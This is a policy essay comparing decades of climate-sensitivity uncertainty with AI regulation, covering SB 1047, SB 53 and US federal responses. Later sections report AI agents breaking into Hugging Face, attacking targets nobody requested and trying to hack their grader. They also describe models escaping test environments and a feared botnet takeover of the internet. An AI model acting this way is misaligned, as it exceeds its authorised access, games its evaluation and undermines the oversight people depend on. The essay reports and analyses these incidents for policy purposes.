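Carbon dioxide traps heat that would otherwise escape to space. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), Charney, Arakawa and colleagues estimated that doubling its concentration in the air would add about 4 watts of heating per square metre, and were fairly confident that this was right to within 25 percent. On its own, that would warm the planet by only about 1°C, according to Carbon Brief. Feedbacks cause the rest of the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds can warm or cool the planet, and their net effect is hard to model.

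Jule Charney and eight other scientists met for five days in July 1979, after the White House science office asked for an independent assessment. The more realistic models they reviewed gave 2 to 3.5 degrees of warming. They settled on a figure near 3 degrees, with a probable error of 1.5 degrees either way, a wide range that still excluded zero. They also looked for any overlooked effect that might make the warming negligible, and found none.

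They also warned that the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the rise in temperature by several decades. People might then see no sign of it until there was enough carbon dioxide in the air to make an appreciable change in climate inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board overseeing the study, wrote in the foreword that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

### The range and the decisions

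The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adopted the 1979 range in its first report in 1990. It labelled the range "likely", which Sousounis (2020) explains as a chance of at least 66 percent. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2 degrees in 2007 and lowered it again in its fifth assessment in 2013. A larger change came in the sixth assessment, where *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees and a best estimate of 3, the same as in 1979.

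| Assessment | Range for a doubling | Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | Decisions that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney and colleagues, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | 334 | No climate treaty for over a decade |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 354 | Climate convention, 1992; Kyoto Protocol, 1997 |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | 384 | Copenhagen summit ends without a binding treaty, 2009 |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | 397 | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
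| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 416 | United States leaves the Paris Agreement for the second time, 2026 |

Governments adopted all three main climate treaties before the range narrowed in 2021, while it was still as wide as in 1979. The United States left the Paris Agreement more than four years after the range narrowed, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) gives February 2027 as the date it will also leave the 1992 convention. The country is no longer trying to reduce its emissions, according to Gelles and Friedman's *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (2026). Governments waiting for a narrower range would have done little before 2021 and more afterwards, so its width seems to have had little to do with these decisions.

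Emissions kept growing in the meantime. Based on figures in Charney and colleagues, burning fossil fuels released an average of about 14 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year between 1958 and 1979. In 2019 people released about 44 billion tonnes, according to Skeptical Science's *How sensitive is our climate?*, though that figure includes deforestation and other land-use changes. About two fifths of the carbon dioxide people released between 1850 and 2019 came after 1989.

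Waiting has option value only if the new information could change the decision, and after four decades of research the best estimate of climate sensitivity was still 3°C. Someone who had waited would have learned mainly that the lowest values, which were the best reason for doing little, were unlikely, and that the highest were somewhat less likely than before. It wasn't foolish to hope for more, since nobody in 1979 could have known that the best estimate would be the same in 2021. Scientists also became more confident than the headline range suggests. *Climate Sensitivity and Feedbacks*, an online reference page, attributes the eventual narrowing of the range to several independent kinds of evidence, including the temperature record and a better understanding of individual processes.

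Some of the uncertainty was about policy rather than science. Charney and colleagues expected carbon dioxide to double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4 percent a year. Growth of 2 percent would delay the doubling by 15 to 20 years, and constant use would delay it until well into the twenty-second century. Energy policy could therefore move the date by more than 70 years, and no one could have learned from research on clouds which policy governments would choose.

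### How opponents of a treaty used the uncertainty

Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, circulated a draft *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* in April 1998, four months after governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol (Walker, 1998). Employees of Exxon, Chevron and the electricity company Southern Company worked on it, as did several think tanks and campaign groups.

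Walker's group openly explained why it wanted to talk about uncertainty. Opponents of the treaty had mostly argued that it would cost too much. The group agreed, but thought this argument made the United States look as if it cared more about its own lifestyle than about the rest of the world. It believed an argument from science would put the country in "a stronger moral position". The argument also worked in a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", where 58 percent said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after being told that some scientists thought there was too little evidence of long-term, human-caused change.

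The group proposed to spend $600,000, plus the cost of advertising, on a media campaign and $5 million over at least two years on a climate data centre. It would recruit five scientists new to the public debate and train them to speak to journalists. Victory would come when average citizens recognised the uncertainties and the media gave "balance" to those who challenged the prevailing view.

The plan isn't proof of fraud. Walker and the others wrote that most "true climate scientists" agreed with them, and they hadn't yet raised the money. But they proposed to measure success by how many people recognised the uncertainty, so research that reduced it would have worked against them. They also wrote that nobody knew for sure whether the climate was changing or whether people had any influence on it, while the scientific range described how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause.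 There were still honest doubts in 1998 about how much of the warming so far people had caused, but those doubts didn't make it any more likely that carbon dioxide had no effect.

Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, gave similar advice in a memo usually dated to 2002. He told Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue", because voters would change their views if they came to believe the science was settled. In a November 2006 interview with Frontline, he confirmed that he wrote the passage but dated it to 1997 or 1998, when he thought the science was uncertain. He said he would no longer write it. In 2019, thinc.blog reported that he had told senators "I was wrong in 2001" and asked people to stop using the memo.

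Luntz's defence may well be sincere, but it shows how an appeal to uncertainty can stay in use after the uncertainty has passed. The IPCC concluded in 2001 that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the previous fifty years' warming, and the passage was still circulating after that. When the interviewer pointed out that the Bush administration had kept using his words, Luntz answered that this was up to them.

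The controversy also influenced people who did not want to delay action. The European Environment Agency left climate change out of the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, its history of hazards that governments were slow to address. It feared that arguments about the climate would distract readers from more settled cases such as asbestos.

### What Exxon's scientists had predicted

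The evidence on Exxon is stronger, because it includes numbers that anyone can check. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, found 16 temperature projections in company memos and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of them, mostly with academic colleagues, and reported the other 4 from outside research. Depending on the counting method, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were consistent with the temperatures that followed. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in independent scientists' projections.

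"Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections" also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect match with observations and anything below zero is worse than assuming no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 67 percent for temperature over time. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

In 2000, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people lacked the understanding "to make reasonable predictions". The company's scientists had been reporting other researchers' predictions since 1977 and making their own since the early 1980s. A briefing that circulated widely among Exxon's managers in 1982 included one of the scientists' own predictions.

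A defender of the company could reply that nobody in 2000 knew how accurate the projections were, since Supran and colleagues tested most of them against temperatures up to 2019. Exxon's scientists had also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. When the company said in 2000 that science could not yet confirm this warming, the statement was within their margin of error. The defence is weaker for later statements. Raymond still said in 2005 that the science couldn't determine whether people were responsible, and his successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2013 that there were uncertainties about the main causes of climate change.

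Two of the study's three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so they have a stake in the subject. But they worked from documents that are now public, and five of the twelve documents with projections were published scientific papers. Exxon had told the public something that its own research contradicted, though it hadn't hidden that research from other scientists.

### The honest case for starting slowly

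The best economic argument for patience takes all of the climate science as given. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, built a model that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In *A Question of Balance* (2008), he recommended a carbon price of about $27 per ton of carbon, rising to roughly $90 by 2050 and $200 by 2100. These prices equal about $7, $25 and $55 per ton of carbon dioxide.

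He had good reasons for the slow start. Power stations last for decades, and replacing them when they wear out is much cheaper than scrapping them early. Clean technology should also get cheaper. Money not spent on early cuts can earn a return elsewhere and pay for larger cuts later.

The last reason depends on the discount rate, the rate at which the model shrinks future costs to compare them with present ones. At 4 percent a year, about the average in Nordhaus's model, $100 of damage a century from now is worth $2 today. At 1 percent it is worth $37. Economists who prefer the lower rate recommend much faster emissions cuts based on the same science, often because they think it wrong to count people for less when they are born later.

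But even at 4 percent, Nordhaus recommended an immediate carbon price. His policy doesn't require a narrower range, because a government can raise or lower the price as it learns more. Most governments at the time had no carbon price, so they weren't following his advice. The recommended starting price was much higher in later versions of his model.

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this kind of analysis paid too little attention to extreme outcomes. Scientists have limited data, so they are unsure both of the climate's sensitivity and of how far it might be from their best estimate. The probability of very high values therefore falls slowly as the values rise, which statisticians call a fat tail. If the damage rises faster than the probability falls, extreme cases account for most of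 the expected damage.

Suppose that beyond 5°C each degree of warming is half as likely as the one before but does three times the damage. Each degree then adds one and a half times as much to the expected loss as the last, and the total grows without limit. To get a finite answer, an economist has to decide how bad the worst case can be, and the recommended carbon price depends largely on that decision.

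Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's result holds only under special assumptions about the shape of the tail and about how much people would give up to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. Taken literally, the result would also justify unlimited spending to prevent asteroid strikes and every other conceivable disaster. Weitzman drew a more modest conclusion, that ordinary cost-benefit figures for climate policy were much less reliable than they looked, and he seems to have been right about that.

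If so, people who were waiting for the likely range to narrow were relying on the wrong measure. A likely range can leave up to a third of the probability outside it. Even in 2021, the IPCC's "very likely" range reached 5 degrees and left some chance of a higher value.

### Article 3.3 and what it left open

Governments addressed the argument for waiting in Article 3.3 of the 1992 *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. They agreed that when the possible harm is serious or permanent, countries should not put off precautions because of a "lack of full scientific certainty". This is one version of the precautionary principle.

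The article rules out one bad reason for delay, but it doesn't specify which measures a government should take, how strict they should be, who should pay or when to start. Numerical limits on developed countries' emissions came only with the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The article also requires measures to be cost-effective, so a government could accept it and still reject each proposal as too expensive. In its July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said that principles like this one are not themselves obligations under the climate treaties, though they guide how courts and governments interpret the treaties' obligations.

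The United States never ratified Kyoto, and the main objections weren't about science. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that exempted developing countries from new limits. Walker's plan, written nine months later, criticized the treaty's opponents for arguing too much about cost. When President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, he cited the economic harm and the exemption for developing countries, and added that scientific knowledge was incomplete. Even if Article 3.3 had removed that last reason, he would still have had the others.

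Countries also had a reason to wait that no rule about evidence could remove. Each country pays the whole cost of cutting its own emissions but gets only a small part of the benefit, because carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted. Even if every country were certain about the science, each would still have a reason to let others go first.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

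In both climate policy and AI, people make commitments while the range of estimates stays wide. A new coal plant gives its owner a reason to burn coal for decades. AI companies build data centres, other businesses come to depend on their models, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Bommasani and colleagues accept that experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are, but warn that early choices about a technology's design and governance can shape its development for a long time. Both kinds of forecast also depend on what governments do. Many AI forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and more research can't settle whether somebody will.

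AI forecasts, however, are much quicker to test than climate forecasts. Supran and colleagues could judge Exxon's earliest projections properly only after forty years. Todd's August 2025 forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was clearly too low by the end of that year. A government can therefore find out fairly soon which forecasters to trust about AI's abilities, which gives it a better reason to wait briefly than it ever had in climate policy. Knowing whom to trust is less useful if an ability arrives before the safeguard against it, and a good record on benchmarks doesn't show that a forecaster is right about the danger.

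AI also has no agreed theory like the physics of heat. Charney's group could calculate the extra heating from carbon dioxide and rule out negligible warming before anyone could detect the warming. Nobody can similarly use a model's computing power to calculate the chance that people lose control of it. The best estimate of climate sensitivity was 3 degrees in both 1979 and 2021, while some AI forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Climate scientists in 1990 could therefore make a stronger case for costly measures than anyone can now make about AI catastrophes. But there is also less reason to expect another decade of research to produce a range for AI that most experts accept.

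A rule on advanced AI would also be much easier to enforce than a rule on emissions, because only a few companies train the most capable AI, whereas nearly every business and household causes some emissions. But wind power can replace electricity from coal, while there may be no substitute for an AI system that would have helped to find new medicines. If a government delays such a system, some patients will be worse off.

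The dispute about discount rates mostly disappears if the harm is close. At 4 percent a year, $100 of damage five years from now is worth $82 today, and at 1 percent it is worth $95. Someone who expects dangerous AI within five years can't justify waiting by discounting future harm, an argument people sometimes made about climate policy.

Nordhaus's gradual approach suits climate change because warming is roughly proportional to total emissions. A government that starts ten years late allows avoidable damage, but each tonne it cuts afterwards still helps. Late safeguards against AI-assisted fraud would also still reduce harm, but a safeguard against a single catastrophe would prevent none of the damage if it were ready a month too late.

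## How much evidence a law should require

The last premise of the argument for waiting puts the burden of proof on people who want new restrictions, but it doesn't specify what they have to prove or how firmly. California's politicians have argued about this since 2024. That September, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, partly because he thought it wasn't based on evidence. A year later he signed a weaker law designed to produce evidence. By November 2026 his administration was recommending powers that in some ways went further than those in the bill he had vetoed.

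### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the vetoed bill, SB 1047. The version the legislature passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), mainly covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

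Before training such a model, developers would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would test it for dangerous abilities. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

Most of these are process rules, which govern how developers work. But the bill also had an important substantive rule, one that limits what developers may build or release. It would have prohibited them from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without needing state approval, but the attorney general could have sued them. If a violation did harm or threatened public safety, the penalty could have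 reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, or about $10 million for the smallest covered model.

Supporters thought this was modest. The *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it didn't require a licence.

### The objection from Congress

Opponents of SB 1047 included Google, Mozilla and eight of California's Democrats in Congress (Roll Call, 2024). One of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons, whereas discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), an industry coalition went further and called the harms "entirely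 theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to kill large numbers of people.

No law against a first catastrophe could meet the coalition's standard. Lofgren made a better argument, about the remedy. Developers had no standard tests for determining with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, so the bill would have based legal liability on guidance that didn't exist yet. She also feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they became liable for other people's misuse, and she wrote "current evidence suggests otherwise" only about this point. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

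Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with chemical and biological weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that models would soon be able to create new pathogens. A federal agency had already published a detailed draft of the missing standards, and the largest developers had promised to run this kind of test. Wiener added that legislators who wait for standards to become completely clear will never pass anything.

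Wiener's evidence was about what models might soon be able to do, while Lofgren had asked about harm they had done. Wiener was right that a preventive law has to rely on evidence about future capabilities. But a company's promise to run a test doesn't show that the test works, so he only partly answered her doubts about the remedy.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He was willing for California to act alone, but wanted any such law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

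His other reasons had little to do with proof of danger. He objected that the bill selected models for regulation by their training cost and how much computing they used, since small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He thought a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill didn't consider where people used a model, and so applied strict standards to a large system even when it was doing something basic.

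Newsom's concern about small models is a reason for a broader law, while his concern about basic uses is a reason for a narrower one. Stronger evidence of danger would not have answered most of his objections. In a press release on the veto, Wiener complained that Newsom's criticisms conflicted, and he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren asked for rules based on "empirical data" but also gave a separate reason for supporting the veto, that the federal government should handle the issue.

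### Marginal risk and highly committal policy

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, the 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other academics, proposed a more careful standard. In the passage that Casper and colleagues quote, it calls for strong evidence for "highly committal policy", so the evidence required depends on how much the law commits the state to.

Comparing costs and benefits supports this. A law is worth having when the probability of the harm is greater than the law's cost divided by the loss it would prevent if the harm occurred. A rule that costs a thousandth as much as a ban and prevents a hundredth as much harm is therefore justified at a tenth of the probability needed to justify the ban.

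The 2024 article also called for research on marginal risk, the added risk that Casado wants governments to understand before they write new rules. In the California report of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues measure it against the risk society already accepts from older technologies, such as search engines. Suppose someone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a dangerous pathogen with textbooks and a search engine, and 3 in 1,000 with an AI model as well. The marginal risk is 2 in 1,000. If the model only repeats the textbooks, the marginal risk is zero, and restricting the model would not lower that person's chance of success.

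How much a model appears to raise the chance of harm depends on what it is compared with. If ten successive models each raise that chance by a tenth relative to the previous model, no single release looks important, but together they multiply it by about 2.6. To account for the total increase, a law has to compare each model with a world without any of these models, rather than with last year's version.

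SB 1047 already incorporated the principle of marginal risk, since it didn't count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. The remaining disagreement was about whether anyone had shown that the added risk was large enough.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think the need for proof depends on whether a law sets substantive rules or governs process. In food regulation, for example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They think limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They consider it a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule helps to supply the missing knowledge.

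In the earlier example, the safeguard costs 10. With a 40 percent chance of a timely warning, waiting costs 12.8 on average, so the government should adopt the safeguard now. If a reporting duty raised that chance to 70 percent, the average cost of waiting would fall to 7.4. The government could then spend less than 2.6 on the reporting duty and still do better by waiting than by adopting the safeguard at once. Someone who wants to delay substantive rules therefore has a good reason to support process rules such as this one.

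Casper and colleagues list fifteen objectives for regulation, none of which assumes that a particular risk is real. Governments could require developers to:

- register their most advanced systems, including those they never release;
- assess the risks themselves and have an independent third party do so too;
- document how much computing power they use and where it is;
- document whether they have a procedure for shutting a system down;
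- report serious incidents promptly.

They also want to protect whistleblowers and let courts compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors'. A company that had written down a danger and ignored it would then look worse in court than a more careful rival, which gives every developer a reason to be careful. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed gave courts this power.

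This approach also weakens Newsom's objection to computing thresholds. A badly chosen threshold can keep a harmless product off the market if it triggers a ban, but if it triggers registration, some companies fill in forms unnecessarily, a burden that Casper and colleagues call practically negligible. His other worry, that a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, still applies, because a process rule would miss that model just as a ban would.

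Casper and colleagues argue that fifteen requirements are not too many, because process rules are generally much less burdensome than substantive ones, and because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. This is convincing for those three companies. A small company with no compliance staff would find the same paperwork harder, which is a reason to exempt small companies or require less of them.

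Another worry is regulatory creep, in which reporting duties lead to restrictions later. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens and can harm companies. But they argue that it would happen because policymakers found the information persuasive, and that it would be strange to protect a democracy from knowing about the products it uses. This is a good reply, but it assumes that legislators get a fair picture. Incident reports record what went wrong and leave out the benefits, so someone who reads only them may favour more restriction than the full evidence supports.

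### What counts as evidence

The California report, which Newsom had requested in September 2024, addressed the question behind Lofgren's letter, whether policy requires evidence of harm that has already occurred. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that it doesn't, writing that we don't have to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do enormous damage. They accepted evidence from historical comparisons, models, simulations and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. One of their historical cases was the early internet, where technical choices lasted long after their risks became apparent.

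They also described what had changed since the veto. One comparison found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI said its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. None of this was a mass-casualty event, but nine months after the veto there was much more evidence of the kind Wiener had relied on, and a good deal of it came from the companies.

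A broad definition of evidence has disadvantages. The nuclear example works because the physics is well understood, and AI has no comparably strong theory. People can also choose the history that suits them, such as tobacco if they fear AI, or a technology that rules held back for no good reason if they fear regulation. These sources can justify taking a risk seriously, but they are less useful for deciding how strict a law should be.

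The report took its account of the policymaker's problem from the *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The 2025 edition calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Early measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary". If governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI's abilities could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. The dilemma applies to some risks more than others. The edition found established evidence of harm from scams and fake sexual images, while the evidence on biological attacks and loss of control was growing but still unclear.

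By November 2026 the dilemma remained, but evidence of hacking by AI models was no longer scarce. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that acting prematurely risks "entrenching ineffective policies", so they worry about bad laws that last as well as wasted effort. They also say that some previously hypothetical risks have now been documented. Models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

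### How SB 53 differs from SB 1047

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the first. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he described it as a blueprint for other states. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and says it was meant to carry out the California report's recommendations.

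| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Harms in view | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Release | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
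| Safety plan | Required before training | Required, and the developer must follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training computing cost, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million |
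| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of safety incidents |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |

Surprisingly, the law Newsom signed has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, which he had criticised for concentrating on the largest models. The findings in *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) acknowledge that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, but leave that problem to later legislation. The threshold seems to have become acceptable once the law mainly required developers to provide information, as Casper and colleagues' argument would suggest.

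However, SB 53 isn't purely a process law. A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is too dangerous, and then comply with it. If the framework promises not to release such a model, the developer has in effect written a substantive rule that the state can enforce. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for what the framework must promise, so a developer can choose weak commitments.

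### What SB 53 has revealed so far

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. Many companies already published frameworks voluntarily, so part of the law's benefit is to make these disclosures more reliable. A developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk now breaks the law, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

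The state gets more information than the public does. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which may be more capable than any model on sale. Both these summaries and incident reports are confidential. The office's first public report on incidents, with combined and anonymous figures, isn't due until 1 January 2027. So eleven months after the law took effect, outsiders can't tell whether developers have reported any incidents.

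California's SB 53 didn't cover at least one serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the state said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definitions help explain why. Three of its four types of critical incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The other covers a model that deceives its own developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

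SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI might well have had to report the break-in under that definition, although its lawyers could have disputed whether the break-in demonstrably raised that risk.

SB 53 mostly leaves out near misses, which is a serious flaw in a law meant to provide early evidence. Near misses are the most useful incidents for a government that wants to act before people are hurt. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm to satisfy opponents. They also removed independent audits, which an earlier version would have required from 2030.

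### Whether process rules replace stronger ones

Critics of this approach worry that politicians will pass a reporting law to avoid passing a stronger one. SB 53's history gives them some support. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), said that late amendments had narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection. Wiener himself now calls Newsom's choice of the narrower law a mistake.

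California still considered stronger measures after passing the weaker law. In September 2026, amid alarm over AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. SB 1047 had no such cap. It required developers to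 be able to shut down their models, but it didn't give officials the power to order a shutdown directly.

Alondra Nelson, one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations, had argued in the 2024 article she co-wrote that highly committal policy should require strong evidence. She may not have changed her mind. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and someone who asked for more evidence in 2024 could reasonably think that much of it now exists.

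So SB 53 doesn't seem to have replaced stronger action, but it did little to prompt it either. The public learned of the best-known incident without the law's help, and California can't count on learning of the next one the same way. The delay may also prove harmful. SB 1047's annual audits would have begun in 2026, whereas the November proposals still need legislation, and then time to write standards and find qualified auditors.

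Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter", and that California will have to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Requiring developers to report near misses would be a good start, since the requirement would be a small burden and would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Legislators could also set a date for reconsidering whether the duties are strong enough. SB 53 requires an annual review from 2027, but only of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers. Unless legislators broaden the review or agree in advance what evidence would justify stronger rules, opponents can keep asking for more evidence, whatever is in the reports.

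## How governments have responded to uncertain AI forecasts

California's politicians argued mostly about evidence of harm, but national officials have also had to respond to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Few of those who put off action have said that the dates are too uncertain, so the argument for waiting doesn't seem to be guiding most of them. More often they have said that the early dates were wrong, that China would gain from any delay to American AI, or that the rules weren't ready.

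### GPT-5 and the early dates

OpenAI released its GPT-5 model in August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Two days later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* summarises the post, which was mainly about the prediction that a single company's AI would start to improve itself, leave every rival behind and give its owner enormous power.

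According to Lichtenberg (2025) in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, Sacks answered that the leading models had similar scores and that companies kept overtaking one another. This was good evidence that no company had pulled away yet, but it couldn't show whether AI would later speed up its own development. Sacks acknowledged that the situation "could change". He was more dismissive of predictions of mass unemployment, which he called "as overhyped as AGI itself". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong".

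Hardly anyone had predicted AGI by August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Even *AI 2027* placed it about two years later. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* noted that the model's time horizon was on METR's existing trend, which gave forecasters little reason to change their minds. The article attributed much of the disappointment to a badly managed launch and to the name, which had led people to expect a much larger model. It raised the concern that policymakers would see less need to prepare.

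A forecast that misses its date should lose some credibility. Suppose a minister trusts two forecasters equally. One gives a 60 percent chance that a dangerous ability will arrive by a certain date, and a 90 percent chance that it will arrive no more than two years after that date. The other puts these chances at 2 and 6 percent. If the date passes without the ability arriving, the minister's trust in the first forecaster should fall from 50 percent to about 29 percent. But the chance that the ability arrives in the next two years is still about 25 percent, because the first forecaster placed most of the remaining probability in those years.

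People who agreed with Krishnan that AGI was not imminent didn't necessarily think it was far away. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, wrote in The New York Times that GPT-5's shortcomings were a reason to rethink government policy. He estimated that AGI was roughly 8 to 15 years away. That leaves time for a safeguard that takes four years to prepare, but a government that wants an inspection treaty that takes fourteen years should already have started.

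Sacks and Krishnan said, with different amounts of confidence, that the people who expected advanced AI soon had turned out to be wrong. Neither claimed that nobody could know when it would arrive, which is the basis of the argument for waiting.

### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

Ten months later, in June 2026, the same administration issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's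 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Neither action required a forecast of AGI. Early access to models is useful whether the first really dangerous one arrives in 2027 or 2040, and the withdrawal concerned two models that already existed. The Commerce Department could also act quickly because it was using a power it already had and didn't need Congress to pass a law.

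Thirty days' notice may be long enough to stop a release, but not to train inspectors or secure a power grid. Outsiders also can't tell what evidence would lead officials to hold a model back, since, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

### The call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the whole industry slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them.

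He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with similar motives and greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

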